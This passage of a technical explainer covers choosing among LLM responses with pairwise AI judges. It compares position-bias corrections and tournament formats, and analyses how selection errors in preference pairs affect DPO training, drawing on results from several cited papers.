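A developer can also save calls by swapping the responses and calling the judge again only when it picks the position it favours. A judge that picks the first response 35% of the time would need a second call for the other 65% of comparisons, or about 1.65 calls per comparison. This would miss pairs where the judge picks the first position in both orders. GPT-4o-mini did that on only 27 pairs, so most of its verdicts for the first response would stay the same after a swap.

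Xu and colleagues compared judging each pair of responses in both orders with placing the responses at random. Judging both orders reduced the share of non-transitive instructions by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

This difference fits the strength of the two judges' biases. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions had at least one pair whose verdict changed with the order. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations involve ties, so the increase doesn't mean that judging both orders produced more cycles.

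Xu and colleagues also found a few cycles between whole models when they randomized which response came first, even in win rates averaged over all instructions. They found none when they judged each pair in both orders.

### Averaging probabilities

A developer with access to the judge's probabilities can use them instead of comparing two verdicts, a distinction Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) make in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. If a judge gives a response a 40% chance of being better in one order and 90% in the other, the verdicts disagree, but the average of 65% favours that response.

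They also compared using the judge's most likely answer with averaging over its possible answers. They ran each pair in both orders on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before naming the better response, averaging raised its accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2%. For GPT-4o without reasoning, accuracy rose only from 89.7% to 90.5%.

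Averaging probabilities works less well when the bias is strong. Suppose a response would win 80% of the time without bias, and the judge's bias is as large as the estimate for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In the model with the order term, the response then has a 3.5% chance of winning when it comes first and a 99.8% chance when it comes second. The average is 51.6%, which falls within Xu and colleagues' tie band.

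Averaging the log-odds instead removes the bias completely in this model and gives 80% again, because b has opposite signs in the two orders. Zhang and colleagues prove that the log-odds from both orders are enough to separate the preference from the bias, but those from one order are not.

This correction needs informative probabilities, but they can become too extreme when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o picked the better response on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict distribution was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. If the probabilities are almost always 0 or 1, averaging them gives little more information than comparing the two verdicts.

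### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

A developer can use a statistical correction to avoid judging every pair twice. They estimate the position bias, b, from a sample of pairs, then subtract it from the log-odds that the response shown first wins each later comparison. For example, if b = −0.62 and the judge gives the first response a 45% chance, the corrected chance is 60%, so the winner changes. The correction needs the judge's probabilities because a verdict of "A" or "B" doesn't show how close the comparison was.

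Without assumptions about the candidates' scores, the logs of ordinary runs alone aren't enough to estimate the judge's position bias. Suppose A, B and C enter in that order, the current winner is always shown first, and each newcomer wins. The log would be the same whether the candidates happened to enter in increasing order of quality or the judge favoured the second position.

Cai and colleagues prove that the effect of being shown first can be separated from the quality of the responses exactly when the comparisons connect all the candidates and include a loop with a nonzero sum. A loop's sum, going around it in one direction, is the number of comparisons in which the response being left was shown first minus the number in which it was shown second.

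A pair judged in both orders is the shortest such loop. A triangle also works, even if each pair is judged in only one order, because three numbers that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. But an ordinary run of L − 1 comparisons never contains a loop.

Combining the logs of many prompts doesn't solve this, since each prompt has its own candidates and scores. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring whole models, which are compared repeatedly across different prompts. A developer who selects responses can judge a sample of pairs in both orders, or assume that randomly sampled responses are equally good on average and use the first comparison of each run. For 100,000 prompts with five candidates each, judging 1,000 pairs in both orders would add only 2,000 calls to the usual 400,000.

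Cai and colleagues tested their correction on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges across three datasets. The estimated biases varied widely in size and direction. They then took the five judges whose verdicts changed most often and kept only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. A method that ignored the order predicted human preferences much less accurately than before, while the accuracy of their method remained stable.

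The method assumes that a judge has the same b for every pair. In a simulation where b varied between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1, the agreement between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.97 to 0.93 (1 means identical rankings). Those rankings combined thousands of comparisons, so many of the errors cancelled out, but in iterative pairwise ranking, an incorrect adjustment to a single comparison can eliminate the best candidate. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that developers should at least estimate b separately for each task and each model that writes candidates.

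### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can also train the judge to depend less on the order of the responses. Cai and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that take this approach, including *FairJudge*. Training takes extra work up front, but afterwards a single call per comparison may be enough, in which case selecting from L candidates again takes L − 1 calls.

A lower flip rate doesn't guarantee better choices, since a judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in either order. Before relying on a judge trained for consistency, a developer should also check its accuracy on pairs where the better response is known, preferably including some where it is the shorter one.

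## What other tournament formats cost and gain

Single elimination takes L − 1 comparisons for L candidates, as many as iterative pairwise ranking, but it can run several of them at once. Other formats make more comparisons so that one wrong verdict is less likely to keep the best candidate from winning.

### Comparisons and waiting time

Single elimination pairs the candidates, keeps the winners and pairs them again until one is left. *Double elimination* drops a candidate only after its second loss. The first loss moves it to a second bracket, and the winner of that bracket meets the unbeaten candidate in the final. If the unbeaten candidate loses the final, the two meet once more. In a *Swiss* tournament, every candidate plays every round, against an opponent with a similar win-loss record. The candidate with the best record after about log₂ L rounds wins, where L is the number of candidates.

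With eight candidates, the formats compare as follows:

| Format | Comparisons | Calls if judged in both orders | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative pairwise ranking | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Single elimination | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 28–30 | 6–7 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 56 | 1 |

Comparisons in the same round don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. If each takes ten seconds, iterative pairwise ranking needs 70 seconds, a bracket 30 and a round-robin 10. The delay matters when a user is waiting for an answer. A developer building a training set can process thousands of prompts in parallel, so the number of calls matters more than the time each prompt takes.

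The judge also reads two responses in every comparison. Guan and Du estimate that their brackets, in which the judge sees each pair in both orders, use up to about four times as many input tokens as judging each candidate alone. With eight candidates, the judge reads 28 responses in such a bracket, compared with 8 when judging each alone. In a round-robin with both orders, it would read 112.

### The best candidate's chance of winning

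Two formats with the same number of comparisons can have different risks of eliminating the best candidate. Suppose the best of eight candidates wins each comparison independently with probability 0.88. In a bracket it has to win three times, so it survives with probability 0.88³ ≈ 0.68.

In iterative pairwise ranking, the number of wins it needs falls from seven in the first two positions to one in the last. In a random order the average is (7 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/8 ≈ 4.4 wins. Averaging the probability of survival over the eight positions gives

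$$\frac{1}{8}\Big(0.88^7 + \sum_{j=1}^{7} 0.88^{\,j}\Big) \approx 0.59$$

The chance ranges from 41% in the first two positions to 88% in the last, whereas every place in the bracket offers the same 68%. The gap between the formats depends on L:

| Candidates | Single elimination | Iterative pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 71% |
| 8 | 68% | 59% |
| 16 | 60% | 40% |

Switching to a bracket gains little with five candidates, the default that Chen and colleagues at Amazon use, but it gains a lot with sixteen, without extra comparisons. With five candidates, the bracket's first round has a single comparison, and the other three candidates skip it.

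In *Random Knockout Tournaments*, Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016) study tournaments where one player is stronger than the rest and the rest are equal. They prove that, among formats that draw each round's players at random, the balanced bracket gives the strongest player the best chance and one match per round gives the worst. Their one-match format draws both players afresh each time, whereas iterative pairwise ranking keeps the winner on for the next comparison. The one-match format would return the best of eight candidates 65% of the time, and keeping the winner on lowers that figure by another 6 points. For schedules fixed in advance, which include iterative pairwise ranking, they credit Maurer (1975) with proving that balanced brackets are best. They conjecture that the balanced bracket remains best when the other players differ in strength.

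Iterative pairwise ranking handles ties better than a bracket does. It keeps its current winner after a tie, so its final pick is within t of the best response, where t is the smallest quality difference the judge detects. A bracket has no current winner to keep, so ties are settled by coin flip. With t = 1, a response of quality 9.0 can lose a coin flip to an 8.1, which can lose one to a 7.2, which can lose one to a 6.3. After three rounds, the winner can be almost 3t worse than the best response.

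### What the extra comparisons buy

The three rounds of a Swiss tournament with eight candidates contain a complete bracket. If there are no ties, the four first-round winners meet each other in the second round, the two still unbeaten meet in the third, and the winner of that comparison is the only candidate with three wins. The other five comparisons can't change the result, so the best candidate again has a 68% chance of winning.

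Those five comparisons do help to rank the rest. Exactly one candidate loses all three of its comparisons, and the developer can use it as the rejected response in a preference pair. Finding the best and worst candidates doesn't require the two third-round comparisons between candidates with one win and one loss. Skipping them reduces the total from twelve to ten, the minimum for finding the best and worst of eight.

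Swiss pairing is more useful for ranking whole models over many prompts. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humour, ranks nine models and measures how well the rankings from two different judges agree, on a scale where 1 means identical. Comparing all 36 pairs per prompt gave an agreement of 0.889, and comparing 12 pairs chosen by Swiss pairing gave 0.861.

Double elimination improves the best candidate's chance much more, to about 85%. The candidate reaches the final unbeaten with probability 0.68 and then needs one win in two attempts, which accounts for 67.2 percentage points of the total. Recovering from an early loss through the second bracket adds 17.5. A round-robin that returns the candidate with the most wins, breaking ties at random, succeeds 82% of the time when the rivals are equal to one another. It does slightly worse than double elimination with almost twice as many comparisons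 because 21 of its 28 comparisons don't involve the best candidate and only give rivals chances to collect lucky wins.

The figure for double elimination depends heavily on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. With eight candidates, a response that first loses in the second or third round must beat the same opponent later to win the tournament. If the judge repeats its mistake in the rematch, the second chance doesn't help.

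*ArenaRL* (2026), which ranks AI agents' attempts at a task, compared double elimination with a random bracket to single elimination with a bracket based on a preliminary ranking. Both used about 2L comparisons, but double elimination ranked the attempts less faithfully. Using comparisons to keep strong candidates apart in the early rounds may therefore help more than using them to give losers a second chance.

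### Five ways to select from the same chess answers

Guan and Du tested several formats on 300 problems that give the moves of a chess game and ask for a legal destination square for the piece that moves next. GPT-5.2 wrote eight candidates per problem, and five GPT-5-mini judges voted on each comparison:

| Selection | Comparisons per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 0 | 57.3% |
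| Single elimination | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.3% |
| Round-robin, most wins | 28 | 75.7% |
| A correct candidate whenever there is one | – | 80.0% |

Swiss and single elimination gave nearly identical results, as expected from the argument about the hidden bracket. They differ by one problem out of 300.

The judges preferred the correct solution in 87.9% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect one. Even so, the bracket returned a correct answer on 87.5% of the problems with at least one correct candidate, well above the 68% in the survival calculation. That calculation follows a single best candidate, but most of these problems had several correct ones, so if one lost, another could still win.

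For the same reason, the draw made little difference. Guan and Du reran single elimination with five random brackets per problem, and accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% and averaged 70.6%. Double elimination scored just above that range, and the round-robin scored well above it. On the other tasks with correct answers, the largest spread was 4.3 points, on a set of 93 mathematics problems.

The formats ranked differently on another chess task, in which the model picks the best move and a chess engine scores it. With GPT-5.2, single elimination scored 1.98 pawns, Swiss 1.94 and double elimination 1.91. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, double elimination came first, but all three scores fell within the range single elimination produced under different bracket draws. Guan and Du did not report a round-robin for this task.

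On the legal-move task, making only 7 of the 28 comparisons in a round-robin lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, or 17 problems. With five judges and each pair shown in both orders, the full round-robin takes 210 more calls per problem, or roughly 3,700 for each additional correct answer.

This result measures the loss from making few comparisons for one task and one panel of judges, but it doesn't show how much of that loss comes from preference cycles. If both formats used the same stored verdicts, they would return the same candidate on every problem with a Condorcet winner, so at least 17 problems (5.7%) would have had no such winner. But random errors can leave a problem without a Condorcet winner just as conflicting criteria can, and Guan and Du's coin flips for tied votes add more randomness. If the bracket used fresh verdicts, the two formats could also disagree because the judges gave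 different verdicts on the same pair.

### Scoring a round-robin

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Copeland's method to choose among machine translations. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and a candidate gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. If the verdict changes with the order, each candidate's win and loss cancel, so the pair counts as a tie.

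They also describe a schedule for two models with eight translations each. The judge runs a separate round-robin for each model's translations, then compares each winner with each of the other model's translations. This takes 142 calls instead of the 240 in a full round-robin of sixteen.

The alternative is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a score sᵢ so that the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible. At the best fit, every candidate's predicted number of wins equals its actual number wᵢ:

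$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

If every pair has been compared once, a candidate with more wins must have a higher fitted score, so ranking by score gives the same winner and the same ties as counting wins. An unbeaten candidate also needs an infinite score for its predicted wins to equal its actual wins, so software has to limit the scores.

A Bradley–Terry model is useful when some pairs of candidates haven't been compared, or have been compared more often than others. It counts wins against strong candidates for more than wins against weak ones, while a simple tally treats them the same. The model also estimates the margin between candidates, which a developer can use to drop preference pairs that are too close.

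Some systems use Elo ratings, a method from chess that updates a player's rating after each game. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) points out that the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose three candidates start with equal ratings, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, in that order. Each candidate has one win and one loss, but A ends with the lowest rating. This dependence on order has no benefit when selecting a response from a finished set of comparisons.

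More comparisons can also produce a worse ranking. In *BracketRank* (2026), which ranks documents for search queries by having groups of them compete, single elimination gave the best overall ranking and the round-robin was substantially worse. The paper attributes this to noise from the additional comparisons. Double elimination did best at putting a relevant document first, which is the task closest to choosing one response.

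### Asking the same question again

A developer can also keep the bracket and ask the judge for several verdicts on each pair. If errors are independent and each verdict is right 88% of the time, the majority of five verdicts is right 98.6% of the time. In an eight-candidate bracket, this would raise the best candidate's chance of winning from 68% to 96%.

On the legal-move task, as on Guan and Du's mathematics problems, repeating the same question helped far less. When the judge was asked once per match which solution was better, the bracket returned a correct answer 59.3% of the time, 2 points above picking a candidate at random. Asking the same question five times per match raised this to 61.7%. Using five judges with different instructions raised it to 70.0% with the same number of calls.

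Persistent errors would explain this. Two judges might both be right 70% of the time but make different kinds of errors. If one has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of five verdicts is right 84% of the time. If the other is always right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, five verdicts are no better than one. On a difficult pair where a judge is right only 40% of the time, repetition lowers accuracy, because the majority of five is right just 32% of the time.

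The five instructions covered overall quality, mistakes, domain knowledge, logic and factual accuracy. A judge that overlooks a blocked rook when assessing clarity may notice it when looking for mistakes. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of better wording, since one of the five instructions might do well alone. Guan and Du found that accuracy rose as they added judges, which suggests that variety helps. Repeating the best single instruction five times would test this more directly.

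### When a knockout is certain to work

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove conditions under which a single-elimination bracket almost always returns a correct answer. The model must have some chance p > 0 of writing a correct solution. For every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, the judge must prefer the correct one with a probability of at least c > 0.5. Repeated verdicts must also be independent. With L candidates and K verdicts per match, they show that

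$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-p)^L + \lceil \log_2 L \rceil\, e^{-2K(c-0.5)^2}$$

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses to an incorrect one in any round. Both terms shrink towards zero as L and K grow, provided K grows fast enough to offset the slowly growing number of rounds. The bound is loose. For eight candidates, c = 0.88 and K = 5, the second term is 0.71, although a lone correct candidate would lose only about 4% of the time.

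Their other theorem keeps K fixed and increases only L. Suppose each candidate in a round is correct with probability p. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates are, or if one is and the judge picks it, so the probability in the next round is

$$p' = p^2 + 2c\,p(1-p)$$

This is larger than p whenever c > 0.5, so every additional round helps and the probability approaches 1.

Iterative pairwise ranking has no such guarantee. If its current winner is correct with probability w, the probability after the next comparison is wp + c[w(1 − p) + p(1 − w)]. As L grows, this settles at

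$$\frac{cp}{cp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

which is below 1 unless the judge or the model that writes the candidates is perfect. For p = 0.3 and c = 0.7, the two procedures return a correct answer with these probabilities:

| Candidates | Single elimination | Iterative pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | 48% | 46% |
| 8 | 58% | 50% |
| 16 | 68% | 50% |
| 64 | 84% | 50% |

The last newcomer is still wrong 70% of the time and has a 30% chance of beating a correct answer, however many candidates the current winner has beaten. In a bracket, both finalists have won the same number of comparisons, so the last opponent is also likely to be correct. A developer who samples dozens of candidates and has a mediocre judge is therefore better off using a bracket, or asking for more verdicts as the run goes on, as Winner Stays does.

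The conditions apply to one problem at a time. On the legal-move task, GPT-5.2 wrote a correct solution 57.3% of the time and the judges were right 87.9% of the time. If every problem had these averages, the formula would predict 97% accuracy for eight candidates, not 70%. But one in five problems had no correct candidate, and judges can do worse than chance on particular pairs.

Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring c > 0.5 for every pair is restrictive. They also analyse a league, in which each candidate meets several random opponents and the one with the highest win rate wins. The league instead requires some correct solutions to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, a condition that neither implies the bracket's condition nor follows from it. A correct solution that always loses to one particular wrong answer can still win the league, whereas a bracket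 drops it as soon as the two meet. But the league fails if a persuasive wrong answer has the highest average win rate.

In their experiments, the two formats performed about equally well. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, a mixture of two models improved from 45% to 55% with a 64-candidate bracket, and from 45% to 53% with a 16-candidate league. With 16 candidates, about four or five opponents per candidate were enough to match a full round-robin. If each comparison counts for only one of the two candidates, as in their algorithm, this takes 64 to 80 comparisons instead of 120. With eight candidates, using the same number of opponents would save little or nothing.

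Guarantees also exist for candidates that vary in quality rather than being either correct or incorrect. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) gives a knockout algorithm that finds a candidate close to the best, using a number of comparisons proportional to L. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. According to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, such guarantees assume strong stochastic transitivity, so they don't cover judges whose preferences form cycles.

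### Knockouts with trained judges

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains judges to reason before they pick one of two responses, without the option of a tie. For mathematics problems with eight candidates each, it compares a knockout with a round-robin scored by Elo ratings. The table shows the share of correct answers for a judge with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion:

| Format | Verdicts per pair | Calls per problem | 7B judge | 32B judge |
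|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 1 | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round-robin | 1 | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout | 8 | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round-robin | 8 | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Making 32 times as many calls raised accuracy by about half a point, so the 5.7-point gap on the chess task is not typical of every task. Replacing the small judge with the large one raised accuracy by 1.8 points with seven calls. A better judge may therefore be a better use of compute than a longer tournament.

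*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the knockout to problems with a definite answer. The judge reads two solutions and labels each one correct or incorrect. The tournament pairs only solutions with different final answers, which avoids comparisons that can't affect the answer. If the judge labels both correct, a random one advances, and if it labels both incorrect, both drop out. As printed, the algorithm can end with no candidate, so an implementation needs a fallback.

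On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a knockout with a specially trained judge averaged 73.0% over three models and three sample sizes. Choosing the most common answer reached 69.4%, and the best reward model that scored solutions one at a time reached 66.3%. On harder olympiad problems, the knockout's lead over the most common answer was only 1.1 points. These experiments tested the judge and the knockout together, so they don't show how much the format contributed. The method also groups solutions by their final answer, which isn't possible for open-ended writing such as condolence letters.

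A strong model that scores each response separately can beat both a knockout and a comparison of all pairs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared the three methods. The model that scored proofs separately selected better proofs for every number of candidates tested, and it needed only one evaluation per proof.

### Spending a fixed budget

A developer who can make more model calls can use them to generate more candidates, compare more pairs, or collect more verdicts per pair. The best choice depends on why the current procedure fails, and testing it on a few hundred prompts with known good responses can show that.

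If the candidates often include no good response, the developer should sample more of them. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Guan and Du found that none of 16 candidates from GPT-5.2 was correct on 57.0% of problems, while the tournament missed an available correct answer on only 1.1%, so no other format could have helped much. On the legal-move task, doubling the candidates to 16 raised single elimination to 72.3%, using 15 comparisons. Double elimination with eight candidates also reached 72.3%, with 14 or 15 comparisons and without generating eight more responses.

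If a good response is usually present but loses, the developer should ask the judge about the same pairs again. Suppose the best of eight candidates wins 88% of comparisons, as before:

| Spending | Calls | Errors change on repetition | Errors persist, but differ between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket, one verdict per pair | 7 | 68% | 68% |
| Bracket, three verdicts per pair | 21 | 89% | 68% |
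| Round-robin, one verdict per pair | 28 | 82% | 82% |

When repeated verdicts on the same pair often differ, the budget is better spent on three verdicts per pair in a bracket. When they rarely differ, the developer should first vary the instructions or use different judges, then add pairs, up to about five opponents per candidate. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake on most pairs, such as preferring the longer response, more verdicts or pairs won't help, and the developer should spend the money on a better judge.

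## What selection errors do to preference data and trained models

A tournament that misses the best candidate can still produce a useful preference pair, because the effect on training also depends on the rejected response. Suppose five responses to one prompt, A to E, have quality 9, 8, 6, 5 and 2. A developer who wants the best and the worst should get A over E. The table shows this pair and three faulty ones. The last comes from another prompt, where all five responses have quality between 6.8 and 7.2 and the judge declares a tie every time:

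| Type of pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | A (9) | E (2) | +7 |
| Weaker | B (8) | E (2) | +6 |
| Reversed | D (5) | B (8) | −3 |
| Tied | 7.0 | 7.1 | −0.1 |

The weaker pair still moves the model in the right direction, since B is better than E, but it doesn't directly reinforce A. The reversed pair moves the model in the wrong direction. The tied pair's label is nearly random.

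DPO gives all of these pairs the same weight at the start of training, so a reversed pair cancels a correct pair of the same kind. If 10% of such pairs are reversed, the net gradient is 80% of what it would be with correct labels.

The balance shifts as training goes on. Let m be β times the difference in log-ratios between the better response and the worse one, and let e be the share of reversed labels among many pairs of the same kind. Correct pairs push m up with strength (1 − e)σ(−m), and reversed pairs push it down with strength eσ(m). The two forces cancel at

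$$m = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With 10% of labels reversed, m settles at 2.2; with 20%, at 1.4; and with 50%, at 0. Scattered reversals therefore weaken the model's preference for better responses. The preference flips only for kinds of pairs in which more than half the labels are reversed, which a consistent bias can cause. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response reverses every pair in which the longer response is worse, so the model learns to pad its answers.

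Tied pairs correspond to e = 50%, so over many prompts their effects on the model roughly cancel, and the main harm is wasted compute. They do more harm if a fixed rule breaks the ties. For example, if the first candidate wins every tie and always comes from the same source, the model learns to imitate that source.

### Which faults produce which pairs

Occasional random errors mostly produce weaker pairs. Suppose the responses rank from A (best) to E (worst). If the judge wrongly prefers B to A but gets everything else right, the pair is B over E instead of A over E. When the developer searches for both the best and the worst response, a reversed pair requires larger mistakes, because the response selected as best has to be worse than the one selected as worst.

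Reversals become more likely if the developer saves comparisons by using a random loser as the rejected response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* calls this option "best-vs-random". When the tournament correctly returns A, the label is always right because every other response is worse. When it returns the candidate of rank r, a random loser is better with probability (r − 1)/(L − 1), which is 25% for B and 50% for C.

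Strong position bias makes both responses in the pair random. Suppose the judge always prefers the response shown second, and the developer makes one full pass to find the best response and another to find the worst, always showing the response carried over from the previous comparison first. The pass for the best response returns the last candidate, because each new candidate wins. The pass for the worst returns the first candidate, because it loses every comparison. If the candidates enter in random order, the worse of these two is labeled as preferred half the time.

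Cycles have milder effects when the rejected response is outside the top cycle, because every response in that cycle beats it. If the chosen and rejected responses come from the same cycle, the judge may have preferred the rejected one, as can happen when the developer leaves the winner out of the search for the worst response.

A developer can catch many of these faults by comparing the chosen response with the rejected one directly, in both orders, and dropping the pair unless the chosen response wins twice. For 100,000 prompts this takes at most 200,000 calls. The check removes most tied pairs, as well as reversals caused by position bias or cycles, but it can't remove reversals caused by a consistent bias, because the judge will make the same mistake again.

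Developers who score each response separately can instead require a minimum gap between scores. The developers of LLM-jp-4 did this, with a minimum of only 1 point for safety data, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. But scores can change with the order of the criteria in the rubric. When *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered the criteria, a different response came first in 21% to 38% of cases, even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure. If the new winner is nearly as good as the old one, the only effect is a weaker preference pair.

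### Pairs selected by comparison and by score

Chen and colleagues, who proposed iterative pairwise ranking, also provided the first evidence that it yields better training data than reward models do. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and sampled five new responses per prompt from each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They built several sets of preference pairs from the same responses and trained the models on these sets.

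To measure the quality of the pairs, they asked another model, Mixtral-8x7B, to compare the chosen response with the rejected one. The table shows how often Mixtral agreed with the label. The last two columns use Llama-3.1-8B's responses to prompts from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, to test selection outside the reward models' usual domain:

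| How the pair was selected | Llama responses | Mistral responses | MS MARCO | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative pairwise ranking, 70B judge | 82.3% | 86.5% | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| Iterative pairwise ranking, 8B judge | 79.5% | 82.5% | – | – |
| Reward Gemma | 76.5% | 71.8% | 70.3% | 68.9% |
| ArmoRM | 75.3% | 68.6% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| URM | 67.6% | 57.9% | 39.6% | 44.8% |
| 70B model, whole list at once | 66.4% | 73.3% | 70.5% | 70.6% |

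Both judges are Llama-3.1 models, and the three names in the middle are reward models. On UltraFeedback, even the small judge did better with pairwise comparisons than the 70B model did when picking from the whole list. Chen and colleagues attribute the 70B model's weak result to position bias, since it often favoured the first candidate.

The paper describes the reward models as no better than random selection on MS MARCO. That roughly fits ArmoRM but not Reward Gemma, which reached 70%. URM did worse than random if a tie counts as half a win, because more than half the time Mixtral then preferred the response that URM had rejected.

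Agreement rates don't distinguish reversed pairs from tied ones. Suppose Mixtral is always right about real differences and guesses on tied pairs. An 82.3% agreement rate could then mean that 17.7% of the pairs are reversed and none are tied, or that 35% are tied and none are reversed. The second possibility would do much less damage in training.

### How the trained models performed

Chen and colleagues trained on the pairs with DPO and several related methods. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. CPO, in their version, adds a term to a similar loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts. Before this training, its win rates were 47.6% and 71.4%:

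| Benchmark and training method | ArmoRM pairs | 8B judge's pairs | 70B judge's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, DPO | 58.1% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| AlpacaEval, SimPO | 65.2% | 66.8% | 85.3% |
| AlpacaEval, CPO | 55.7% | 82.9% | 79.7% |
| Arena-Hard, DPO | 79.9% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Arena-Hard, SimPO | 84.1% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Arena-Hard, CPO | 74.0% | 85.9% | 83.4% |

Across both models, both benchmarks and five training methods, training on the 70B judge's pairs gave higher scores than training on ArmoRM's in 19 of 20 comparisons, and training on the 8B judge's pairs did so in 18. All three exceptions were with SimPO on Arena-Hard. In that setting, Llama scored 80.0% with the 8B judge's pairs and 84.1% with ArmoRM's. Mistral scored 72.0% with ArmoRM's pairs, 70.8% with the 70B judge's and 67.4% with the 8B judge's.

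Some of the improvements are also too small to be meaningful. With DPO on Arena-Hard, the 70B judge's advantage over ArmoRM is 0.6 points, or three prompts out of 500. The same change in training data raised the AlpacaEval score by 15 points, far more than sampling error could explain.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge produces better data. Their results support this for Mistral, where the 70B judge's pairs did better than the 8B judge's in eight of ten comparisons. For Llama, the 70B judge's pairs did better in only five of ten.

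### What the experiment leaves open

Mixtral judged both the preference pairs and the trained models. If it shares a bias with the Llama judges, such as one toward a certain format, the Llama judges select more responses in that format, the trained model learns to produce them, and Mixtral scores them higher. The large improvements might then partly reflect this shared bias rather than better answers. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs would have helped distinguish the two.

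Mixtral also always compared the chosen response as the "candidate" with the rejected one as the "baseline". If each role had a fixed place in the prompt, Mixtral's position bias would raise or lower every agreement rate in the table. This would affect the percentages more than the ranking of the methods.

The experiment also included no reward model as large as the 70B judge and never had the 70B model score responses one at a time, so its results can't separate the advantage of comparing responses from the advantage of using a capable prompted model. Liu and colleagues later compared the two methods with the same judge throughout, although in reinforcement learning and not with DPO. Qwen3-14B reached 48.4% on Arena-Hard after training on separate scores, 49.4% with rankings of the whole list, and 51.6% with pairwise win rates. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, separate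 scores did better than win rates.

Chen and colleagues tested iterative pairwise ranking without swapping the response order or comparing it with a round-robin. Ties were frequent, so the order in which responses entered the comparison may have decided many winners. Their data show that the method beats certain reward models, but not how much it loses by assuming transitivity and symmetry. A round-robin that judges all ten pairs in both orders would take 20,000 calls for 1,000 prompts. A separate judge or human raters could then compare its winner with the iterative method's wherever the two differ.

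### Whether the worst response is the best one to reject

Iterative pairwise ranking finds only the chosen response, so the developer has to decide how much effort to put into selecting the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that making the rejected response even worse helps little once the two responses differ enough in quality.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this in detail. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt they picked out seven responses: the highest and lowest scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side of it. These give 21 possible pairs, so they trained 84 models with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the highest-scoring response is the chosen one:

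| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Mean + 1 SD | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

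For all four models, rejecting the worst response worked worse than rejecting one 2 SD below the mean. Training on the extreme pairs reached the lowest loss, which Xiao and colleagues say may be a sign of overfitting. A plausible reason is that the worst of 200 responses is often obviously broken, so the model can tell it apart without learning what makes a good answer. Pairs with a small gap gave the worst results, even though ArmoRM's labels ranked the better response first.

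In the same experiment, when the rejected response was 2 SD below the mean, choosing a response 2 SD above the mean instead of the best one changed the win rate by between +0.4 and −1.6 points. A response 2 SD above the mean is about the fifth best of 200, so missing the best of a large sample does little harm.

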